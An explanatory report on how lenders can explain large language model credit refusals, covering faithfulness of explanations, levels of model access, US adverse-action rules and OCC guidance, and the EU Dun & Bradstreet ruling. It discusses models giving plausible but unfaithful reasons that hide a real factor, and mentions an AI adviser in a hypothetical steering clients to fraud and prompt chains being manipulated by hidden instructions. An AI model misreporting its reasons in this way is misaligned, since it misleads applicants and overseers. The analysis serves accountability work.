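# Explaining the outputs of large language models to customers and regulators, and what open access adds

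## Explanations and access to a model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, and users can prompt it to judge, summarise or explain. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) report that financial firms still apply AI mostly to internal work, but they expect its use to spread to core business such as underwriting. An organisation that lets a model judge people must tell a refused person why, and must satisfy its supervisor that it understands the system.

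Regulators have not agreed on a definition of explainability, and existing definitions differ in emphasis. United States banking agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. Under the OECD's principles, people affected by an AI system should be able to understand how it reached an outcome. Under either definition, what anyone can explain depends partly on how the model works and partly on how much of it they can see.

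### How a language model produces an output

All the cases use the same invented example. A lender gives an LLM an application showing income of $48,000, debt payments at 41% of income, seven months in the current job, two late payments and a note about a career break. The model outputs "decline" and adds that the debt payments are high and the time in the job is short. The reply does not mention the career break.

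To get from the application to that reply, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network passes these lists through a series of layers, and each layer multiplies and combines them using the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed. The intermediate results are the activations. Weights stay the same for every applicant; activations belong to the processing of one input. The last layer gives a score to every token in the model's vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

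$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution. Suppose only "decline" and "approve" have scores high enough to matter, and "decline" scores one point more. The probability of "decline" is then 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again for the next token, repeating this until the reply is complete.

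So the same application, submitted again at a temperature of 1, would come back as "approve" about one time in four. The software could instead take the top-scoring token every time, but *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) reports that few people now run models that way, and that the main commercial services do not offer fully deterministic generation. An explanation can cover why "decline" was likely, but not why it was drawn, because the draw is random.

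A conventional scoring program might contain a line that rejects any applicant whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, and an engineer could point to it. The program that runs an LLM contains instructions for multiplying numbers, and it uses the same instructions for a loan application and a recipe. Anything that functions as a lending rule is spread across the model's weights. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. Training adjusted them to make the model better at predicting text, and nobody wrote them individually.

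The model generates the reasons in its reply by the same token-by-token procedure. In the example the verdict comes first, so the sentences about debt and job tenure cannot have influenced it. They may still give the correct basis for it, but the fact that the model wrote them doesn't prove that they do.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what produced the output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds a third criterion, utility, which is whether the explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as deciding when to trust the model.

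An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. The model's reasons, high debt payments and a short time in the job, are plausible because a loan officer would expect to read them. But if the model would have approved the same application without the note about the career break, those reasons are unfaithful, or at best incomplete, and the applicant never learns that the note counted against the application. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that the way developers train LLMs favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and that most evaluations of models' explanations of their own outputs had checked only plausibility.

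Plausibility is easy to measure by asking people, but faithfulness is harder because nobody can observe a model's "true reasons" and compare an explanation with them. Every test is therefore a proxy, and Sun calls the validity of these proxies an open problem. For free-text reasons like those in the loan example, a common test is to insert something into the input. If adding the career-break note flips the verdict and the model's reasons never mention the note, the reasons fail. Critics reply that a pass shows only self-consistency, since the model could produce the verdict and a matching explanation by separate routes. Different proxies can also give conflicting results. Sun and her co-authors trained models to score better on one measure of faithfulness for written reasoning and found that the gains did not reliably carry over to other measures. A claim that a method gives "more faithful"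 explanations therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

### What the applicant, the firm and the supervisor need

The applicant wants to know what decided their case and what they could change or contest, so even an accurate technical description of the model would be of little use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call an explanation of a single decision a local explanation. They suggest that a counterfactual often serves a layperson best, such as a statement that the bank would have approved the mortgage if the average debt had been 15% lower.

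The firm's own validators, who check the model independently of the people who built it, need a global explanation of how the model behaves across thousands of applications and where it fails. They would want to know whether it marks down career breaks in general, and whether it does so more for some groups than others. Many validators are at a disadvantage because their firm bought the model from someone else. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they use, because of third-party models. Rules on this differ widely. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells firms to treat a third-party model as unfit for purpose if they do not fully understand it. By contrast, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced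 the American guidance of 2011, leaves generative AI out of scope, as American Banker reported in *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

A supervisor needs evidence it can check itself, so that it can hold the firm responsible for unsound or discriminatory decisions. It also needs to know how far to trust the explanation method. FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, has looked more closely at explainability where firms had to justify decisions to clients, investors or auditors. It asked what drives a model's results and how the model behaves under different conditions. Many guidelines scale their demands to a model's risk and count complexity as a risk, so the models that are hardest to explain face the strictest explanation requirements.

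### Four kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input, such as the debt payments, the late payments or the career break, contributed to the output. An analyst can compute it by deleting or altering each part and measuring how the output changes, or by using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each token.

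A counterfactual describes how the output would differ if a given part of the input changed. For example, the model would have approved the loan if debt payments had been 35% of income. The analyst finds the counterfactual by submitting altered applications and looking for the smallest change that reverses the decision.

A model's own account of its decision is either the reasons it gives afterward or its chain of thought, the reasoning text that some models write before they answer. This account is easy to obtain and read, but it may leave out what led to the decision, even when it is a chain of thought written beforehand.

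An account of a model's internal computation identifies the activations and weights that carried information from the application to the verdict. For example, it might identify a pattern of activations that represents unstable employment. Researchers test the account by changing those activations while the model runs and checking whether the verdict changes as predicted.

Each kind of explanation has known weaknesses. Two standard checks on attributions are to delete the highest-scoring parts of the input, which should weaken the verdict, and to keep only those parts, which should preserve it. Both checks give the model incomplete text unlike its usual input, so a change in the output may reflect the oddness of the text rather than the importance of what is missing. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that small changes in the data can produce drastically different attributions. Counterfactuals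 partly avoid the problem of unusual inputs, since a complete application with a lower debt figure is an ordinary input. But a counterfactual reports only one change that would have altered the verdict, and several unrelated changes may each be enough to do so. For internal accounts, Sun notes that a match between an explanation and some selected internal signals may capture only part of the computation.

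### Levels of access

The applicant's lawyer, the lender and the company that built the model have very different levels of access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the terms that much later work uses. Black-box access allows only queries, grey-box access gives a limited view of the model's internals, white-box access gives a full view of them, and "outside-the-box" access covers training data, code and documentation. The table orders these levels by what each lets someone compute, and each row adds to the rows above it.

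| Level of access | What its holder can do | Explanations that become computable |
|---|---|---|
| Query-only | Send inputs and read replies | Counterfactuals; feature attribution by deleting or altering parts of the input; the model's own account. Replies vary, so each needs repeated queries |
| Output probabilities | Read how likely the model made its answer and, with the full distribution, the alternatives | The same three kinds, in finer detail: an attribution can register a fall in "decline" from 73% to 60%, even where the verdict stays the same |
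| Weights | Run a fixed copy, read and change activations, compute gradients, train the model further | Feature attribution from gradients; accounts of internal computation; checks of the model's own account against its activations |
| Training data and code | Search what the model learned from; repeat or vary the training | Accounts of where a behaviour came from, such as the training texts behind a harsh view of career breaks |

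Three of the four kinds are thus available, at least in principle, to anyone who can send queries. In practice, query-only access is unreliable over time, because a provider can change a model without notice or withdraw it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 releases. If an applicant complains in autumn about a refusal in spring, the model that was used may no longer exist, and no one can then compute a counterfactual for it. A commercial service may also wrap the model in hidden instructions, filters and web search, so a test of the service cannot show which component produced the refusal. A validator needs to know that to fix the fault, though it hardly matters to the applicant, since the whole service refused the loan.

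The second row is mostly unavailable for commercial models. Some services return the probability of the tokens they generated, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no service since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that gives the full distribution or the probability of a token the user picks. A lender might learn the probability of "decline" but not of "approve". Asking the model how confident it is doesn't supply the missing probability, because a model cannot access its own output probabilities and the number it writes has no guaranteed relation to them.

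A lender that has a model's weights can reproduce an earlier output, provided that it also keeps the prompt, the software versions and the hardware settings. It can also examine the model's internals. A model whose weights anyone may download is open-weight; a fully open model comes with its training data and training code as well. *Instella* (2025), which presents a fully open model, classes the Llama and Qwen families as open-weight and OLMo and SmolLM as fully open. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) argues that studying a model includes studying its training data and procedures, so releasing the weights alone should not be called "open source". Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) explain in *Open-Access AI* that if a model overuses the word "delve", outsiders who hold only the weights can see that it does, but can do little more than guess which training texts are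 responsible. They compare the task to working out a cake's ingredients and baking method from the finished cake.

In practice, access does not always follow the order of the table. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model and information about it as separate scales. A supervisor could well receive a description of the training data without seeing the weights. The paper combines the two scales into three levels, from black-box access with minimal information (AL1) through grey-box access with substantial information (AL2) to white-box access with comprehensive information (AL3). None of these levels requires publishing the model. A developer can let an outsider run analyses on the internals through a controlled interface while keeping the weights on its own servers.

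A lender that buys in its model usually has the logs, the prompts and the documents that the model consulted, which the table leaves out. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) call this position "grey-box" and consider it the most common one. Casper and colleagues use the term in a different sense. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine an AI adviser at a financial firm that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can replay its logs and look for a corrupted document, the provider can check whether someone tampered with the training data, and the regulator, with only inputs and outputs, reaches the least certain conclusion. The scenario is hypothetical and they measure nothing, but it divides the evidence among the three parties realistically.

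### Whether more access gives better explanations

Casper and colleagues argue for access to a model's internals because explanations based on queries alone often fail to identify which inputs caused a decision, and a firm that wants to hide a harmful practice can manipulate them. Internals also provide evidence that queries cannot. Suppose no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether an application mentioned a career break. That would be a stronger sign that the model ignores career breaks than any number of test applications, which can reveal a bias but never rule one out. However, most of the hard results they survey are about using deliberately hostile inputs to find a model's failures. For explaining individual decisions, they claim that internals make more methods available, but they don't show that those methods give more accurate answers.

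*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends querying a model as a way to audit it. An auditor can submit the same application repeatedly with one detail changed, which no one can do with a human loan officer. The results show how the system behaves, though they may not show how it computes its outputs. That may be enough for an applicant who wants to know whether a lower debt would have changed the decision. More detail can even make an explanation harder to follow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research on cognitive load suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. They also observe that a model's future behaviour remains hard to assess even when its weights are public.

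Michaelov and colleagues, who favour open models for research, concede that such models "merely provide the opportunity to interpret results transparently". The eight cases that follow test whether more access to a model has yielded explanations that are more faithful to it, or more useful to the applicant, the validator and the supervisor. A faithful explanation can be less useful than one obtained with less access. An analyst with the weights might correctly trace the invented refusal to the career break, which the applicant cannot undo, while a few plain queries show the applicant that a smaller debt would also have been enough to avoid the refusal.

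## A loan refused in the United States

Suppose the lender in the loan example is a national bank in the United States that rents its LLM from a vendor and can only send it queries. When the model outputs "decline", the bank must give the applicant a statement of reasons, and binding federal rules govern its contents. The bank must also satisfy examiners from its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), that it has its models under control. The guidance on controlling LLMs is new and not binding.

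### What the notice must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds including race, sex, marital status and age. It also requires a lender that takes "adverse action" to give the applicant specific reasons in writing, or to explain how to obtain them. Adverse action includes refusing a loan, closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives the lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. Section 1002.9 of the regulation requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't simply tell applicants that they fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

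The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers Regulation B. Its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This is a requirement of faithfulness, in the sense used earlier. A lender breaches it by giving a reason it did not act on, however sensible that reason would seem to a loan officer. In the bureau's example, a lender whose scoring system marked an applicant down for the age of their car must disclose that, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan.

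The rule is otherwise undemanding. It does not specify how many reasons a lender must give, though the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so a notice may say "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The rule also does not require the lender to offer a counterfactual.

For conventional scoring systems, the CFPB describes two acceptable ways of choosing the principal reasons. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who passed or only just passed the threshold; more exactly, those whose total was at or slightly above the minimum. The other uses the average among all applicants. Either way, the lender computes a shortfall for each factor and reports the largest:

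$$d_i = \bar{s}_i - s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the applicant's score on factor $i$ and $\bar{s}_i$ is the average score of the comparison group. Suppose a scorecard gives the applicant 22 points for debt, 18 for time in the job and 41 for payment history, and the comparison group averages 40, 30 and 50. The shortfalls are 18, 12 and 9, so debt is the leading reason, followed by time in the job.

An LLM has no points to compare. A bank could imitate the method by changing one item in the application at a time to a value typical of applicants whom the model narrowly approves, and measuring how far the probability of "decline" falls. The CFPB accepts other methods for scoring systems if their results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes, but nobody can check this directly for an LLM, because those two methods require points. The bureau's comment on "judgmental" systems doesn't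 fully fit an LLM either, since it refers to what "the person making the decision" reviewed. But the general requirement of accuracy covers both kinds of system, so a bank would gain little by arguing over which one an LLM is.

A bank can reduce the problem by how it designs the system. When an application goes through both a scoring stage and a judgmental stage, the reasons for refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the LLM only copies figures out of documents and the bank decides by scorecard, the reasons come from the scorecard's points. If the application passes the scorecard and is then turned down by the LLM, by the same logic the reasons must come from the factors the LLM used, even if the scorecard already counted them.

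### The CFPB's circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars to the agencies that enforce consumer law. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau said that the law does not permit lenders to make credit decisions with models so opaque that they can't identify the reasons for a refusal, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. It added in a footnote that, because methods that explain a model after the fact only approximate it, a lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models.

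Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusal. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the list if it wasn't the real one. If an algorithm refuses people because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate, even if the lender regards profession as a guide to future earnings. If a lender cuts a credit line because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to name details such as the type of shop or the goods.

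On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with 65 other guidance documents. In the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the acting director, Russell Vought, gave three reasons. The bureau wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on firms; it was cutting its enforcement back to what statute requires; and firms could not claim to have relied on documents that were never binding. He wrote that much of the bureau's guidance had departed from the statutes, but did not name either circular as an example. He also described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The CFPB's public list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, still included both circulars in June 2026.

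The circulars only set out how the bureau read existing rules, and those rules still bind lenders after the withdrawal. In August 2026 the official interpretation still contained the accuracy requirement and the example of the car, and it has no exception for complex models. Neither the Act nor the regulation gives a bank the defence that its LLM is too opaque to explain. Banks have lost the bureau's worked examples, which were useful because they dealt with data that applicants don't expect a lender to consider.

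Enforcement has changed more. The CFPB promised not to prioritise action against firms that depart from the withdrawn guidance. But the OCC and the other banking agencies also enforce consumer credit law, as do state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice. Vought cited this overlap as a reason for the bureau to do less. Refused applicants can also sue, though someone who receives a plausible but false reason has little cause to suspect that it is false.

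### Three draft notices

The bank in the example drafts three versions of its letter. The first reads, "Your application did not meet our lending standards," which Regulation B specifically rules out. Ticking "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" on the sample form would be more specific, but it would be a guess, because nothing in the case suggests that the model counted an income of $48,000 against the applicant.

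For the second draft, the bank copies the reasons in the model's reply: "Debt payments in relation to income; length of employment." The wording is specific and short enough, and it resembles that of many lawful notices. Whether the notice is lawful depends on whether these were the principal reasons for the refusal, which the bank hasn't checked. If the note about the career break was a principal reason, the notice omits a reason that the rule requires the bank to disclose. It may also include a reason that played no part. "Length of employment" would not cover the omission, since a person can have taken a career break and still have spent a long time in their current job, and the 2023 circular treated profession and projected income as different reasons even though they describe much the same cause. The model's reasons could be right, in which case the notice would be accurate, but the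 bank would have no evidence of that to show an examiner or a court.

For the third draft, the bank tests the model. It submits the original application 400 times, then changes one detail at a time and submits each new version 400 times. Each replacement value is typical of applicants whom the model narrowly approves. The figures below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Version of the application | Share of runs ending in "decline" | Fall from the original |
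|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 73% | – |
| Without the career-break note | 31% | 42 points |
| Debt payments at 35% of income instead of 41% | 44% | 29 points |
| No late payments instead of two | 66% | 7 points |
| Three years in the job instead of seven months | 71% | 2 points |

With 400 runs of each version, chance can move the gap between two rows by about six points in either direction. The fall for time in the job could therefore be due to chance, and the fall for late payments is barely larger than that margin. The career break and the debt payments stand out, and the third notice, which contradicts half of the model's account, reads: "Gap in employment; debt payments in relation to income."

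This draft has the strongest case for meeting the rule, but the tests have limits. The size of each fall depends on the replacement value, so a bank could move debt to the top of the list by testing debt payments at 20% of income. Taking the values from applicants who were narrowly approved limits that freedom and follows the logic of the CFPB's own method for scorecards. Changing one detail at a time can also miss factors that matter only in combination. No test can account for the random draw that settled this verdict, and Regulation B does not list chance as a reason for refusal. A bank could reduce the role of chance by running each application many times and taking the majority verdict.

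The tests may also reveal a legal risk to the bank. If most of the applicants who mention career breaks are women who left work to raise children, the bank faces a possible sex discrimination claim, which rewording the letter won't remove. Congress and the courts had this effect in mind. In a passage that the CFPB quoted, a federal appeals court reasoned that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating. The second draft defeats that purpose because the applicant, and quite possibly everyone at the bank, never learns that the career break counted.

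Running five versions 400 times each takes 2,000 queries for one refusal. A bank might instead test a sample of refusals and, if the model's stated reasons usually agreed with the results, copy those reasons into the rest of its letters. But the duty applies to each notice, and 95% agreement would still leave one applicant in twenty with the wrong reasons, so sampling is a sensible way only to validate the method overall. Feature attribution could take less computation, if it works reliably on LLMs.

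### What examiners expect

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the guidance that was the main American text on model validation for the next 15 years. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Under it, validators assessed whether a model's design and assumptions were sound, monitored whether the model kept working as conditions changed, and compared its outputs with what later happened. The guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understood the model, had not built it, and had enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

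A scorecard suits this procedure because validators can read the points it awards for each factor, question any that look wrong, and compare its predicted default rates with the actual ones. An LLM that outputs "decline" gives them no list of points and no predicted default rate. They can still test its outputs and track the loans it approved, but they have no written lending rule to assess.

On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced the 2011 text with new guidance, issued as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. It still covers validation and monitoring, and the OCC expects it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI, which includes LLMs, and agentic AI, meaning systems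 that act with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

So a bank that replaces its scorecard with an LLM moves from a model the guidance covers to one it doesn't, even though the LLM is much harder to validate. A commentary in American Banker complained that the agencies had left bankers to resolve many of their concerns about AI themselves. The agencies promised to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, "in the near future", but in June 2026 the request was still only a plan, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling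 changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate request from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another banking agency, about its examinations of banks' IT. It is unclear whether the joint request has appeared since June.

CNA, citing unnamed sources, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had already begun asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending. The regulators were relying on existing frameworks for model risk, vendors and consumer protection. By October, the regulators were also asking whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

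On 4 November 2026 the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners whose title is the federal government's new official term for AI. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into four tiers of risk. One factor is explainability, meaning whether someone can trace an output to a rationale sufficient for legal obligations such as adverse action notices. The OCC places real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the one below.

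That test bears on both of the bank's duties. An examiner who follows it would want to see the basis for the letters to refused applicants, and the 2,000 queries would be a better answer than the model's own account. The pressure on the bank is still weak, since Regulation B is binding but the framework creates no new requirements and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

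Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that, under the framework, validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary from run to run, or if a change to the model or the prompt alters its behaviour. Both conditions apply to the bank in the example. The table of results above describes one version of the model under one set of instructions, so the bank would have to repeat the tests after any update.

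### When the model belongs to a vendor

Regulation B makes the lender responsible for giving reasons, even if its vendor keeps the model secret. It protects a lender that sends notices through a third party only against that party's mistakes, and only if the lender supplied accurate information and kept reasonable procedures. A bank that passes on false reasons generated by its vendor's model does not meet these conditions, because it never had accurate information to supply.

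Supervisors have long accepted that banks cannot inspect every model they buy. In their 2011 guidance, they asked banks to validate vendor models by the same principles as their own, but recognised that a vendor might withhold code and implementation details. In that case, a bank was to rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the results with other models or data. The third draft notice is based on the same technique.

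When assessing risk under the OCC's new framework, examiners may consider whether a bank relies on in-house or third-party models and whether it can explain or trace their outputs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions. For a refused loan, those records would include at least the application as the model received it, the full prompt, the model version and the reply. The bank can store all of these but not the vendor's model, so it may still be unable to re-run the decision.

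Contracts can help with some of this. The law firm Polsinelli, whose advice appears in PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*, warns that a vendor may switch the underlying model under a contract signed before the product contained any AI. It recommends that banks find out which models and providers are involved and consider negotiating for audit rights and notice of material changes. With advance notice, the bank in the example could repeat its tests before using the new version on loan applications.

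Meanwhile, the agencies have proposed looser guidance on vendors to replace their 2023 version, which they believe banks applied too uniformly and read as more prescriptive than it was. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, banks would match their scrutiny to the risk of each relationship and could accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical. An LLM that refuses loans should count as high-risk, but a bank could also record a vendor's refusal to open its model as a risk that is impractical to reduce.

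### Accepting models that nobody can fully explain

In a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat the difficulty of explaining LLMs as a reason to reconsider the rules. Existing explanation techniques are unstable, and they can also be inaccurate and produce misleading explanations. Few national authorities have written specific guidance on model risk, and what exists tends to focus on models that banks use for regulatory purposes. Many of these guidelines don't mention explainability, but their requirements for documentation, validation and independent review presuppose it. These requirements would be hard to meet with complex AI models, especially those that belong to a third party.

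Strictly enforcing such rules would keep complex models out of important work, even when they outperform the models they would replace. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to recognise a trade-off and allow a less explainable model if it performs better and has adequate safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they propose limiting complex AI to certain kinds of risk or applying an output floor, a minimum below which the model's result cannot fall.

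The proposal is most convincing for capital. A bad capital model can leave a bank holding too little, and a floor limits that harm whether or not anyone understands the model. A refused applicant has no equivalent protection. If an LLM predicts defaults better than a scorecard, more people who would repay may get loans, but that does not make the reasons given to a refused applicant true. Regulation B does not let a lender give less accurate reasons because its predictions are more accurate. The case for a trade-off also assumes that the complex model performs better, which a bank would first have to establish for its own lending.

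Michael Hsu, acting comptroller of the OCC from 2021 to February 2025, has called for a more decision-focused approach to LLMs, as Central Banking's *Ex-OCC chief urges new approach to AI explainability* reports. In *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*, published in the online financial policy publication Open Banker, Hsu argues that interpretability was only ever a means to an end. Risk managers can take apart a conventional model that fails, like a mechanical watch, and replace the broken piece. Nobody can yet do that with an LLM, and in a bank the LLM is only one component of a larger system. He wants supervisors to ask whether the bank can see enough of the whole system to diagnose a failure and fix it, which he calls actionability.

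He proposes three ways to see more. One is to read the model's chain of thought. Another is to break a task into a sequence of fixed prompts, written by the compliance team, so that staff can check each step. His example is a ten-step investigation of suspicious transactions, with separate prompts to summarise the transaction, mark warning signs as true or false, and list missing information. The third, for systems of several agents, is to record what each agent did and passed on.

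Fixed prompts could help considerably with the loan example if the bank controls what each step receives. One prompt could extract the debt ratio, the time in the job and the number of late payments, and a later one could decide on those three figures alone. The sentence about the career break could not then influence the decision directly, and the bank would know this from the system's design, without testing the model. If the final prompt receives the whole file again, the bank loses that assurance. Some of Hsu's own steps are weaker than they look. For example, in his fourth prompt, he asks the model for the five main drivers of its risk score "with weight percentages". Like a confidence level that a model writes down, these percentages need not correspond to anything in its computation.

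Hsu concedes that chains of thought can be unfaithful, that prompt sequences can become brittle and are open to manipulation through hidden instructions, and that records of agents may be incomplete. He still considers these techniques a more practical way to manage risk than waiting for breakthroughs in interpretability. That seems right for many of a bank's systems, where errors such as a wrong fee or a missed sanctions match usually come to light. Credit refusals are harder because his approach depends on somebody noticing a failure. An applicant who receives the second draft notice sees two sensible reasons and has no grounds to complain, so nothing prompts the bank to diagnose the fault. Even if the bank found and repaired it, the people already refused would still not know why they were refused.

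None of these rules or proposals requires a bank to have access to its model's weights. Regulation B requires the reasons to be accurate but lets the lender choose how to find them. The 2011 guidance allowed for vendors that withhold their code, and its replacement does not cover LLMs. The law firms' accounts of the OCC's framework mention tracing and records, but not weights. Hsu wants regulators to tell banks explicitly that they need not open the black box.

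With access to the model's weights, the bank could produce the third notice from five runs instead of 2,000 queries, and without sampling error. The verdict comes first in the model's reply, so a single run of each version would give the exact probability of "decline". A vendor could provide the same benefit by disclosing the probabilities of both answers without releasing the weights. Hosting an open-weight model would give the bank a fixed copy to test, but the choice of model could interest an examiner. Several widely used open-weight families, including Qwen, come from Chinese companies, and Khaleej Times reports that American regulators have been asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology.

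## A phone contract refused in Austria

In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes mainly from data protection law. Unlike an American loan applicant, a person who is refused generally has to ask for the explanation. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people find out what data an organisation holds on them. If the organisation makes automated decisions about them, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what that phrase requires (Case C-203/22). The dispute was about a conventional credit score, so applying the ruling to LLMs takes some inference.

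### What the customer learned

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns an Austrian mobile operator that refused to enter into or extend a contract costing €10 a month with a customer whom the Court calls CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company, which found her not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that it did not have to disclose anything more because of a trade secret.

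CK had received a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting". In 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. She then asked the City of Vienna to enforce that ruling. The city refused, saying the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the ruling.

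The little information she had received also appeared to be wrong. The score the company sent her indicated very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The Vienna court that heard her next challenge saw clear signs that the company's information was factually wrong.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information CK would need. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitled her to all of it.

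### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if a contract requires them, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can contest it, give their own view and demand that a human intervene.

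Dun & Bradstreet had only produced a score, and the operator turned CK away. The law firm Arthur Cox summarises an earlier CJEU judgment, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), as holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with someone. The company that computes the score therefore can't avoid Article 22 by pointing out that somebody else refused the customer.

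A lender that lets an LLM decline applications without human review plainly falls under Article 22. If an employee signs off each decision, the lender might argue that it is not solely automated. *SCHUFA* weakens that argument when the employee almost always follows the model, but the case concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it is less certain to apply to staff within a single lender.

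### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

The CJEU began by comparing translations of the phrase. The words used for "meaningful" mainly convey usefulness in Dutch and Portuguese, relevance in Romanian, and importance in Spanish and Polish, while the English and German words can also mean that the information is easy to understand. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other, so the information has to be both relevant and intelligible. It also noted that the Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles" where the English has "logic".

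The Court then considered the purpose of the right, reasoning that people can't put their view or contest a decision effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced in their case. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and easily accessible form. The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful to how the decision was made, much like the accuracy requirement in the United States. The requirement that the information be concise and intelligible adds a test of whether the person can use it.

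The Court ruled that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet the requirement. At a minimum, people must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. An organisation must explain the processing even when it is complex.

The Court also suggested that, for profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual in the sense used earlier. The judgment allows a national court to accept a counterfactual, but it doesn't require one or guarantee that one will always be enough.

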